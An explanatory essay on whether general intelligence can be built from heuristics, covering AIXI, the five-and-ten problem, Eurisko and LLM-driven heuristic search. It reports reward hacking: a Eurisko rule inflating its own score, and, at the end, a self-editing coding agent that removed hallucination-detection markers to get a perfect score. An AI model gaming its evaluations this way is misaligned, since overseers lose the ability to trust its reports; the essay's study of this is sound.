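# Can general intelligence be built by accumulating heuristics, without first solving its foundational problems?

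## The question and the three unsolved problems behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and act well across very many kinds of problems, including new ones. Researchers disagree about what it takes to build one. Some expect AGI to come from accumulating heuristics, or useful rules of thumb, along with methods for learning more of them and choosing among them. Others think certain questions about reasoning must be answered first. Still others expect a large enough search, such as the training of a neural network, to find a general way of reasoning that no human has written down.

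Three problems supposedly need to be solved before general intelligence can be built. The first, naturalized induction, is how a reasoner can learn about a world that contains the reasoner as one of its physical parts. The second, counterfactual reasoning, is how it should work out what would follow from actions it is not going to take. The third, logical uncertainty, is what probability it should give to a mathematical statement before anyone has proved or refuted it. Much of the work on these problems comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit.

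### Terms

A heuristic is a rule or learned procedure that works often enough to be useful in some range of cases, with no guarantee outside it, such as "look for lost keys in yesterday's coat." A heuristic-learning method produces new heuristics from experience or from older ones. Examples include a cook tasting each batch and rewriting the recipe, evolution, and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. A selection mechanism determines which heuristic to use or trust in a given case. A commuter uses one when following the navigation app in strange towns but ignoring it near home.

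General intelligence is harder to define. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, define it as the ability to solve arbitrary solvable problems, a standard that no human meets. The looser definition above fits an ordinary person who moves abroad and learns a new language, tax system and trade within a few years.

In this dispute, a gear is a part that a builder adds to a system to do one particular job. A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of different actions. A messy AGI is one that search or training produced without a theory of how it reasons, and a principled AGI is one that somebody designed from such a theory.

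### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The foundational problems are easiest to see as flaws in idealized models of intelligence. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an ideal agent, AIXI. No real computer can run either, but theorists use them roughly as engineers use a frictionless surface.

Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a stream of data as follows.

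1. Take every program that a computer could run, and give each one the weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight.
2. Run them all and compare their output with the data so far. Discard every program that got any of it wrong.
3. Let the survivors vote on the next item, each with its weight.

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only three programs matter, with lengths invented for the example. A 6-bit program that prints zeros forever has the largest initial weight, 1/64, but the second digit rules it out. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over and has weight 1/1,024. A 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones, and has weight 1/16,384. The two remaining programs both fit the data but predict different fifth digits. Their weights are in the ratio 16 to 1, so the next digit is predicted to be 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

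The weights are less arbitrary than they look. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of their own environment, describes them as the result of feeding coin flips to a universal computer, so that a particular 10-bit program has one chance in 1,024 of turning up. It also suggests treating the programs as experts and the weights as trust. If each predictor is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, Solomonoff induction is guaranteed never to fall more than 10 bits behind a 10-bit expert, however long the data run. The shortfall against the best single option is called regret, and this limit on it holds even if no program on the list generates the world. In the vocabulary above, Solomonoff induction is a selection mechanism over every computable predictor, which makes it a sort of idealized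 collection of heuristics.

AIXI adds actions. At each step the agent sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward, and its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and put out observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant give the rule for choosing action number $k$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

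The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program $q$ that, given those actions, would produce exactly that sequence of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ on the universal computer $U$. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best response at each step, and the outermost maximum picks the action to take now. The calculation therefore includes only futures in which the later actions are also chosen to maximise reward, and excludes any in which something else chooses them.

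Some known limits apply even before the three problems arise. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no finite computation can even approximate AIXI in general, although there is a procedure whose guesses eventually become correct for a version allowed to earn slightly less than the maximum reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that, without further assumptions about the choice of universal computer, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even at bandit problems, which are repeated choices among slot machines with unknown payouts.

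### Naturalized induction: the anvil

Consider a robot that runs a close approximation of AIXI on a computer in its chest, with an anvil within reach. Its hypotheses can describe its arms, its metal case, the weight of the anvil and even the individual transistors, but not the fact that those transistors choose its actions. This is because AIXI's formula represents the choice by a row of maxima, outside every program that serves as a hypothesis. *Anvil Problem*, a reference entry, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who predicts that AIXI and a computable variant of it will one day "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

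In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to fear being harmed by anything in the game. They call such an agent a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

AIXI cannot be repaired by adding the agent to its own list of hypotheses, because those hypotheses are all programs of a certain computable kind and AIXI itself is not computable. For the same reason, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, AIXI cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI. The computable variant, AIXI*tl*, has a similar problem. It tries all programs up to length *l* that run for at most *t* steps, and *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue by the MIRI writer Rob Bensinger, notes that this takes roughly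 *t* times 2 to the power *l* steps. AIXI*tl* therefore needs far more computation than any hypothesis it can consider, so it cannot be one of its own hypotheses.

Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, states the open problem as one of building an algorithm that predicts accurately while treating itself, its input data and its own hypotheses as made of the same physical stuff as everything else. The entry lists five pieces of work:

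- finding out exactly where approximations of AIXI go wrong;
- choosing a formal language for hypotheses;
- deciding how exotic a physics that language should be able to express;
- setting prior probabilities for "bridge hypotheses", which link what happens inside the reasoner to what happens in the world (for instance, that a certain voltage in a certain camera goes with the input the system labels "red");
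- reasoning correctly from the fact that one exists at all, for example when there may be several copies of oneself.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, poses questions that Solomonoff answered for an observer outside the world but that nobody has answered for one inside it: which possible worlds contain this particular algorithm, what it would mean for one of those worlds to be simpler than another, and how the agent should be scored.

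In the dialogue, defenders of AIXI reply that engineers could punish the robot slightly whenever it lifts an anvil or nears a cliff, and that a Solomonoff predictor generalises very well from such lessons. Bensinger answers that the robot would then be learning what its trainers consider dangerous, which leaves out whatever they have not thought of. It would also learn that the punishments stop when the trainers' hands are nowhere near the button. This seems right, but people who believe in an immaterial soul mostly avoid physical dangers, so a wrong theory of oneself need not be fatal.

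The claim that AIXI cannot represent its own death is also too strong. Some of AIXI's programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat the shortfall as the probability of death and prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with zero reward. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative.

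So AIXI's hypotheses include a world in which observations stop once the anvil lands, but AIXI has difficulty learning that this hypothesis is likely. It has only experienced a history in which observations kept arriving. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of death along that history falls towards zero however dangerous the world is, although the estimate can stay high for actions it has avoided. AIXI has no hypothesis in which damage to the machine changes how the machine chooses, so a robot with a corrupted memory is a harder case for it than a dead robot.

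Partial repairs exist. *Anvil Problem* mentions one that redefines what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change, in which the agent's own actions become part of the data that its programs must explain. They test it on one of the simplest possible worlds, where the reward copies the action. If an adversary picks the actions, the predictor may never become confident of this rule. If the probabilities are first rescaled to add up to one, it learns every deterministic world. Whether the agent's own choices would ever look like an adversary's is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter prefer "reflective" AIXI, which extends the class of hypotheses with a special randomising device so that the agent fits inside it, though this version still needs unlimited computing power.

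### Counterfactual reasoning: the five and the ten

To answer an ordinary "what if" question, such as what would have happened if the bus had left on time, we change the departure time, keep everything that doesn't depend on it the same, and follow the consequences. This works because we are outside the scenario and can change one part of it.

A program that can read its own code may be able to prove which single action it will take. If it then asks what would happen if it took a different action, it is asking what follows from a contradiction. Probability theory doesn't help, because the probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. For an action the agent is certain not to take, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

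Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This procedure looks sensible. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if the agent takes the ten it gets 0".

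1. Suppose that a proof of P exists.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds it. Since 5 beats 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent took the five and got 5. The second half is true as well: the agent did not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own logic is strong enough to establish that much.
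5. Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, covers exactly this situation. Any such logic that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself.
6. The proof of P therefore exists. The agent finds it and takes the five.

More thinking does not help, since the agent has made no logical mistake. Demski and Garrabrant admit that the set-up is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five when it finds a proof. An agent that treats both bills alike and acts on the shortest available proof takes the ten in this simple world. But in a world that pays the same amounts by a more complicated route, the shortest proof can again be spurious.

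Making the agent less sure of what it will do doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that always turns left but grants that a cosmic ray might make it turn right. The ray would have damaged its circuits, so the agent expects turning right to go badly for reasons unrelated to the road. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then works better, because its expectations then rest on experience. But an action taken once at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Someone applying to be a security guard might get away with a single theft that nobody could have predicted, but an interviewer who can read character will never hire a person disposed to steal.

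Agents that learn without proving anything about themselves have a milder form of this problem. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

The problem is harder when an agent faces a copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The usual method changes one player's move while holding the other's fixed, and so recommends betrayal. But two copies of one deterministic program make the same move, so the method relies on a case that cannot happen. The agent needs a logical counterfactual, which is a statement of what would follow if a computation with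 a fixed output, here the agent's own decision, had a different output. Nobody has a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals. It is also unclear what should count as a copy, and Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language and one that makes the same move 98% of the time.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that because people take the ten without effort, human decision-making must involve something that no current formal account captures. They do not expect real machines to leave ten-dollar bills on the table for the reason described above.

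### Logical uncertainty: a distant digit of pi

The 87,653rd digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't computed it and has to bet on whether it is a 7 could reasonably put the chance at one in ten. Over many bets at those odds on distant digits, that person would about break even.

The number is inconsistent with standard probability theory, which requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be the axioms of arithmetic together with the definition of pi, and give A probability 1. If the digit is a 7, A implies that it is, so "the digit is a 7" must have probability 1. If the digit is something else, A implies that it is not a 7, so the statement must have probability 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes this point with the same digit. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence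 of what it believes, a property that philosophers call logical omniscience.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised the puzzle about his own theory of personal probability. A person who wanted to obey the theory in full would have to compute the digit before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls Savage's problem "entirely general", and it extends far beyond mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate marble machine with two exits. An engineer may know every lever in it and still not know which exit the marble will take. A similar difficulty arises in predicting what a piece of software will do or how a plan will unfold.

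A natural repair is to apply the rule about implication only after someone has proved the implication, but this doesn't answer the original question of which probability to use before the proof. One in ten isn't right for every digit, either. For the first digit of an enormous power of three, a sensible probability of a 1 is about 30%, because numbers that grow by repeated multiplication start with 1 about that often.

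The reasoner needs a logical prior, an assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. Demski and Garrabrant explain that Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment can be fully consistent with a rich enough mathematical theory. If a reasoner starts from an inconsistent assignment and updates on each new theorem, its probabilities may swing back and forth forever. Soares and Fallenstein report that Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with attractive properties in 2013, and that Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no computation can approximate it. The best-known later attempt, *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a computable method that arrives at about 10% for distant digits of pi.

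The problems are connected. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code and is logically omniscient also knows its next action, which is how the five-and-ten problem starts. Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up omniscience does not solve it. An agent smaller than its world could know the correct laws of physics and still be unable to work out most of their implications.

### Possible, feasible, trustworthy

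"Can AGI be built without solving these problems?" runs three questions together, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

The first question is whether such a machine is possible at all, given unlimited time and computing power. A blind search through all programs would eventually reach an AGI if any program is one, which nearly answers the question but has almost no practical use, because the search might take longer than the lifetime of the stars. The second question is whether the machine is feasible with the computers, data and time that people can actually get, and answering it requires engineering and evidence. The third is whether anyone could trust the result, meaning they would have good grounds for expecting it to behave well in untested situations.

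MIRI's researchers accept that general intelligence might be built without first solving its foundational problems, but they doubt that such a system could be trusted. Soares and Fallenstein write that it might be possible to design generally intelligent systems before anyone understands highly reliable reasoning, and they consider that prospect dangerous. They say that existing methods of counterfactual reasoning, though unsatisfactory, "seem powerful enough to support smarter-than-human intelligent systems", which could then systematically act in undesirable ways. *MIRI’s Approach*, an essay by Soares, argues similarly that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without probability theory, but would have lacked the tools to understand what they had built.

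The same group has also made claims about capability. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that an agent with AIXI's blind spot might avoid destroying itself but would still be poor at improving itself, because it could not see that changing its hardware changes its future choices. If he is right, at least one of the three problems limits what a machine can do, as well as how far people can rely on it. Experiments can more easily provide evidence for or against a claim about capability than one about trust.

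### Who has to do the solving

"Solved", like "can", is ambiguous. It may mean that the builders understand the problem, that they have written a solution into the system, or that the system has acquired a working solution in training.

In practice, a problem can be solved in one of these senses but not in another. Theorists understand prediction by an outside observer very well, thanks to Solomonoff, but nobody can program his solution into a machine because it is uncomputable. An engineer can program a robot to keep away from anvils without any theory of how a mind should represent its own hardware. Mathematicians learn through practice to hold reasonable degrees of belief about open conjectures. Suppose a network that had never been taught a theory of logical uncertainty assigned a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of pi, and sensible probabilities to other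 unproved statements. It would have solved the problem in the acquired sense, even though its builders had not solved it in any sense.

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether the foundations must come "first" arises because the two sides mean different things by solving them. Those who expect heuristics to suffice can accept that an AGI will need some way to handle all three problems, and say that training will provide it. Those who want the theory first mostly mean that the builders need to understand the problems, so both sides could be right about the same machine.

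An acquired solution may still not be good enough to trust, as the five-and-ten problem suggests. An agent that wrongly expects an action to turn out badly will not take it, so neither the agent nor anyone watching it will see the result that would have corrected the mistake.

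## The case that accumulated heuristics are enough

People who expect heuristics to be enough usually start from the human mind, which was the only general intelligence that existed when most of them were writing. They describe it as a large collection of limited parts. In their view, no human brain contains anything like Solomonoff induction, and a builder needs good parts, a way to make more of them, and a way to choose which one to use.

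### Minds made of many parts

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, gave the best-known version of this view in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Its *Prologue* describes a mind as a society of small processes, each able to do only some simple thing that needs no thought. Intelligence appears when enough of them connect in the right ways. Minsky says, somewhat apologetically, that he found no "tidy base of neatly ordered principles", and he suspects the reason lies in the mind itself, since much of its power seems to come from the messy ways in which its parts connect. Near the end of the book he says more firmly that intelligence gets its power from the diversity of its parts, not from any single perfect principle.

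In a later interview, Minsky applied the idea to survival. He thought animals have a collection of mechanisms that each help with some situation, and that an animal with enough of them stays alive. In his view there is no survival instinct, although people often cite one to explain why animals eat. If he is right, the robot with the anvil doesn't need a correct theory of its own hardware. A fear of heavy falling objects, a pain signal and dozens of similar mechanisms might be enough. Bensinger's objection to training the robot by punishment still applies, though, because such mechanisms cover only the kinds of danger that evolution or the builder has already met.

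In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) also blamed much of what machines could not yet do on the search for a unified theory. He wanted builders to combine neural networks, which he considered inherently poor at reasoning, with logical systems, which he considered inherently poor at rough analogies. His judgement of networks now looks wrong, since large ones reason well enough to write mathematical proofs.

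John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, made a stronger claim in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He argued that any program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes its owner stupid about others, so there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence. In his account, a brain is tiny compared with the world, so evolution gave it shortcuts that throw away nearly all the information and still produce useful answers. Each shortcut is an "idiot savant" about its own subject, such as spatial relations, contagion or other people's faces. A bundle of them handles more subjects than any one does, but there are always some it handles badly.

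Tooby offers no proof of the law, and taken literally it is false, because learning long multiplication doesn't make anyone worse at recognising faces. The law works better as a claim about shortcuts that rely on an assumption. For example, the visual system assumes that light comes from above, which helps people tell bumps from dents, but it also makes a photograph of a crater look like a hill when the light comes from below.

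His list of what a bundle needs is more useful. The system has to work out which problems each program, and each combination of programs, does more good than harm on. It needs common formats so that programs that store information differently can exchange it. It also needs rules for which program overrides which. Tooby learned about this halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with the need to keep climbing to safety. These jobs belong to the selection mechanism, which has to work across every subject the specialized programs cover. Anyone who holds the "no general principle" view therefore has to find some generality in that mechanism or show that more heuristics can do the choosing.

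### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI, reached a similar view by thinking about innovation. In 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson thought this very unlikely because he doubted that there were a few powerful insights into thinking left to discover. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

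Hanson's favourite comparison is between minds and cities. He cites an estimate that about 2,700 square miles of land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people there have organised themselves. Nobody understands at a deep level why the arrangement works, and nobody expects a mathematician to produce a theory of cities and build a vastly better one from scratch, because a city's success depends mostly on getting a great many details right. Hanson thinks that minds are similar, with so many interdependent parts that they improve best by gradual changes. AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed him, summarises his view as saying that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

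In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after his live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gives five reasons for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of thinking are rare. Most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements. The largest changes in history, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, seem to have worked by spreading innovations further and faster. Experienced AI researchers say proposed new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Lenat concluded from his program Eurisko, described below, that knowledge was the bottleneck. And most successes in AI had come from using cheaper hardware to run old methods with more computation, or from combining many small contributions, as in IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

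People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Yudkowsky's side could cite this correlation against Hanson, since it seems odd if a mind is a collection of separate tools. Hanson answers that the correlation could come from clever people marrying each other, from tasks that draw on several abilities at once, or from a chemical resource that the whole brain shares. None of these explanations requires clever people to have a piece of architecture that others lack.

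This seems a fair answer, but the people who made all those small improvements to ploughs, engines and cities already had general intelligence. They noticed what was going wrong, thought of a change and judged whether it had helped. So the history of technology shows that general minds can accumulate an enormous stock of specific tools, but not whether such tools can add up to a general mind. To settle that, we would need cases where the tools did some of the inventing.

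### AM: new concepts from small edits

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build intelligence from heuristics. His paper *The Nature of Heuristics* describes them as "compiled hindsight", meaning advice that would have helped if one had had it earlier. If so, a program that keeps records of its own work should be able to derive some heuristics from them.

Lenat began with a program called AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts. He frankly described how it had worked in *EURISKO* (1983). AM started with elementary ideas about sets and 243 heuristics, which suggested what to try next and judged the results. It stored each concept as a short piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example of it. For example, the code for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could generalise this by replacing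 the word for "set" with the word for "list", which produced a test for lists of lists. This was a sensible concept, and AM then looked for examples of it and for patterns among them.

AM went on to find arithmetic. Lenat attaches little significance to this because he had already given AM "bags", collections that can contain the same item more than once, which are the natural way to represent numbers for adding. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same small edits mostly produced rubbish. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

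The obvious remedy was to find new heuristics for the areas of mathematics that AM had opened up, and Lenat decided to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore.

### Eurisko: rules that rewrite rules

Eurisko, which Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed over the following six years, stored everything it worked with as a "unit", a sort of index card with named slots. It had units for numbers, weapons, games and users, and for the kinds of slot. Most units had a score, called Worth, between 0 and 1,000.

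In Eurisko, for example, the unit for an energy gun in a space-war game had two scores. The first measured how useful the gun was to a spaceship. It fell from 500 to 100 because, in simulated battles, a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to the gun, and the ships that carried it kept losing. The second measured how useful the unit was to the program. It fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time drawing analogies between this gun and other weapons and got nothing out of them.

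A heuristic was a unit too. Some of its slots held conditions for when to use it, others held actions, and others kept records of how long it took and how often it had failed. Eurisko ran in a loop:

1. Pick a topic, such as games or number theory, and take the highest-rated task from that topic's list, for instance "find examples of prime palindromes".
2. Collect the heuristics attached to the concept in question or to any more general concept, and check their conditions.
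3. Carry out the actions of those that apply. These may create new units, change old ones or add tasks to a list.
4. Record the time, the memory and the results, and decide whether the task deserves another turn.

Because heuristics were units, step 3 could create and change them as easily as anything else. In Lenat's example, a rule called H12 had often been successful, and another rule recommended trying to generalise anything with a good record. A third rule found that H12's conditions were joined by "and", and made a copy that joined them by "or". The copy's conditions were met far more often, but it was useful no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules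 were bound to be too broad, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time while it recorded how well they worked. The rule against replacing "and" with "or" survived, as did a variant of a rule against generalising that kind of condition.

So heuristics can produce heuristics, including heuristics about how to make better ones. They can also speed up a search. When Lenat used Eurisko to simulate evolving animals, random mutation made almost no progress. Progress became rapid once the program picked up rules such as "changes in this trait tend to help when that one changes too". A single generation might then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. Lenat admits that nobody knows whether real biology works this way.

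The scores also caused problems. One of the first rules that Eurisko created rose almost to the maximum Worth. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, and took some time to find out that the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. Because the rules could edit the whole program, including any safeguard, the programmers finally had to make a small part of the code impossible for them to edit. Another new rule recommended deleting every machine-written heuristic, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

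### The fleet tournament

The most famous result came from a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the better-designed fleet usually wins with little need for tactics. A ship has about 50 parameters with perhaps 10 possible values each, which gives around $10^{50}$ possible designs. A fleet may contain up to 100 different ships, so exhaustive search was infeasible.

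Lenat typed in 146 units that described the game and a conventional starting fleet of about twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko made variants of the fleet and simulated battles between them, each taking 2 to 30 minutes. It then compared winner and loser, proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner, and tested these on old battles or on new ones designed to tell them apart. The first changes to the fleet were random. Later ones followed the rules, such as using more ships, smaller ships and more armour. One very general rule was that the best choice is usually nearly extreme, and the final fleet fitted it, with 96 ships when the limit was 100.

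In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's 20, leaving 81 against 15. The next round left 70 against 11, and three rounds later the enemy had no ships left. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of the best designs useless or illegal. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, whose main ships were very fast and unarmoured instead of slow and heavily armoured.

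The second win is better evidence than the first for the view that heuristics are enough. The new rules had made the old designs obsolete, but the general heuristics still worked. One of them, "nearly extreme", quickly led to a ship with practically no defence that filled a key role in the new fleet. Still, moving from one set of Traveller rules to another is a much smaller change than moving from Traveller to medicine.

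Lenat also cautions that Eurisko had found little of use to a real navy, since it had mostly discovered loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship could fight on. The program ran for 1,300 hours of computer time, and about every twelve hours Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and thought that neither could have won alone.

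### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko did less well in fields people had already explored. In mathematics, it considered another thousand concepts in about 500 hours of running. It rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to sets or numbers. When Eurisko edited its own code, it made occasional improvements but introduced many bugs, and its attempts to change the code that controlled the main loop always caused bugs.

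Lenat's explanation in 1983 was about representation. He decided that AM had really explored the space of very short LISP programs, not mathematics. Because the designers of LISP had built it on mathematical foundations, a small random change to a short program for one useful concept often produced a short program for another. AM's success therefore looked to him "much more like a fluke". Small random changes did not work as well on heuristics, because some of the early ones had conditions or actions that took more than a page of code, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it.

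Lenat tried to solve this by cutting the code into smaller pieces with known jobs. Many rules printed something as their last action, for instance, so he made a separate slot for final printing. After years of this, the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and the old edits began to produce sensible variants again. But every new subject needed its own slots, and Eurisko was inventing about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics. Lenat and Brown give a similar account in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, and admit that learning heuristics by discovery was far harder than anyone realised at the start.

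Yudkowsky read the episode differently. In 2008 he called Eurisko possibly "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built", more thoroughly able to rewrite itself than either humans or natural selection. It ran out of steam anyway, and he explains this with a number, $k$, which he borrows from nuclear physics. Suppose that each improvement makes possible further improvements worth $k$ times as much. A program that optimises other programs might make itself 20% faster, use the extra speed to gain another 4%, then 0.8%, and so on:

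$$0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.25$$

With $k$ at 0.2, the process levels off at 25%, however long it runs, but with $k$ above 1 it keeps growing. A nuclear chain reaction dies out at 0.9994 new neutrons per neutron and grows at 1.0006.

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had a low $k$ because it lacked "insight", by which he meant abstract knowledge of a problem's structure, like the knowledge of calculus that lets a person skip most of the search. Eurisko changed itself either blindly or by following some simple rule.

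Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko so much ought to consider what its author, Lenat, had learned from it. By then Lenat had moved on from the problem of representation. He had come to think that architecture was overrated and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Since 1984 he had been building CYC, a hand-made store of common sense. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten statements about them. The plan was to continue until the system knew enough to read and ask questions for itself. The abstract of a later talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, describes computers as fine idiot savants that lack the millions of ordinary facts people fall back on. Lenat wanted to give specialized programs a shared base of knowledge, whereas Tooby would have added more such programs.

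Yudkowsky, who was dismissive of CYC, proposed testing a system by replacing every English word in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. CYC, he thought, would be left with a little counting and logic, because all it contained about Paris was how the word "Paris" related to other words. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin any person's ability to hold a conversation, and that conversation is a real ability. He granted that CYC held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he added that CYC still did not learn fast, and that Lenat might have collected too little knowledge, or the wrong knowledge, or stored it in the wrong format. Some forty years after Lenat started, CYC had still not begun to teach itself in the way he had hoped.

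### Language models as a source of new heuristics

Eurisko had little knowledge built in, and its edits usually broke things. A large language model is trained on a great deal of code and text about most subjects, and when it changes a page of a program, the result usually still runs. Since 2023, researchers have used such models in place of blind edits like Eurisko's.

Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, describe the usual loop, in which a language model proposes a heuristic, a computer tests it, and the model uses the result to propose another. One of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. A simple solver builds the tour one city at a time, and the heuristic is the formula it uses to score each possible next city. The computer tests a formula by running the solver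 on sample maps and measuring the tours. Nguyen and colleagues trace this line of work to FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, and report that such loops can match or beat heuristics designed by human experts.

The best-known successor is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the output. Gemini, Google's language model, suggests edits, and AlphaEvolve keeps the better programs to draw on for later suggestions. One of its results is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 when applied twice. The saving grows with the size of the grid, because one can treat a big grid as a 4-by-4 arrangement of smaller ones and apply the method again at every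 level.

AlphaEvolve also made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's suggestions, so this is the kind of loop Yudkowsky was describing. But at 1% a round, $k$ along this route was far below the point where the process would sustain itself.

Another 2025 system is closer in spirit to Eurisko. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are extremely hard to find, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. Its program is a coding assistant that edits its own source code and keeps an archive of earlier versions, so a mediocre version can still lead to a good one. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. Newer models score well above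 50% without such a loop, so the 30-point gain is more interesting than the final score. The program achieved this gain by improving the code around its language model, for instance with better tools for viewing and editing files, without changing the model itself.

Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the assistant from claiming to have run tools that it hadn't run. They detected these false claims using special markers in its logs, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers. The system could edit its own evaluation, the same weakness that Eurisko had four decades earlier, when one of its rules added its name to other rules' discoveries.

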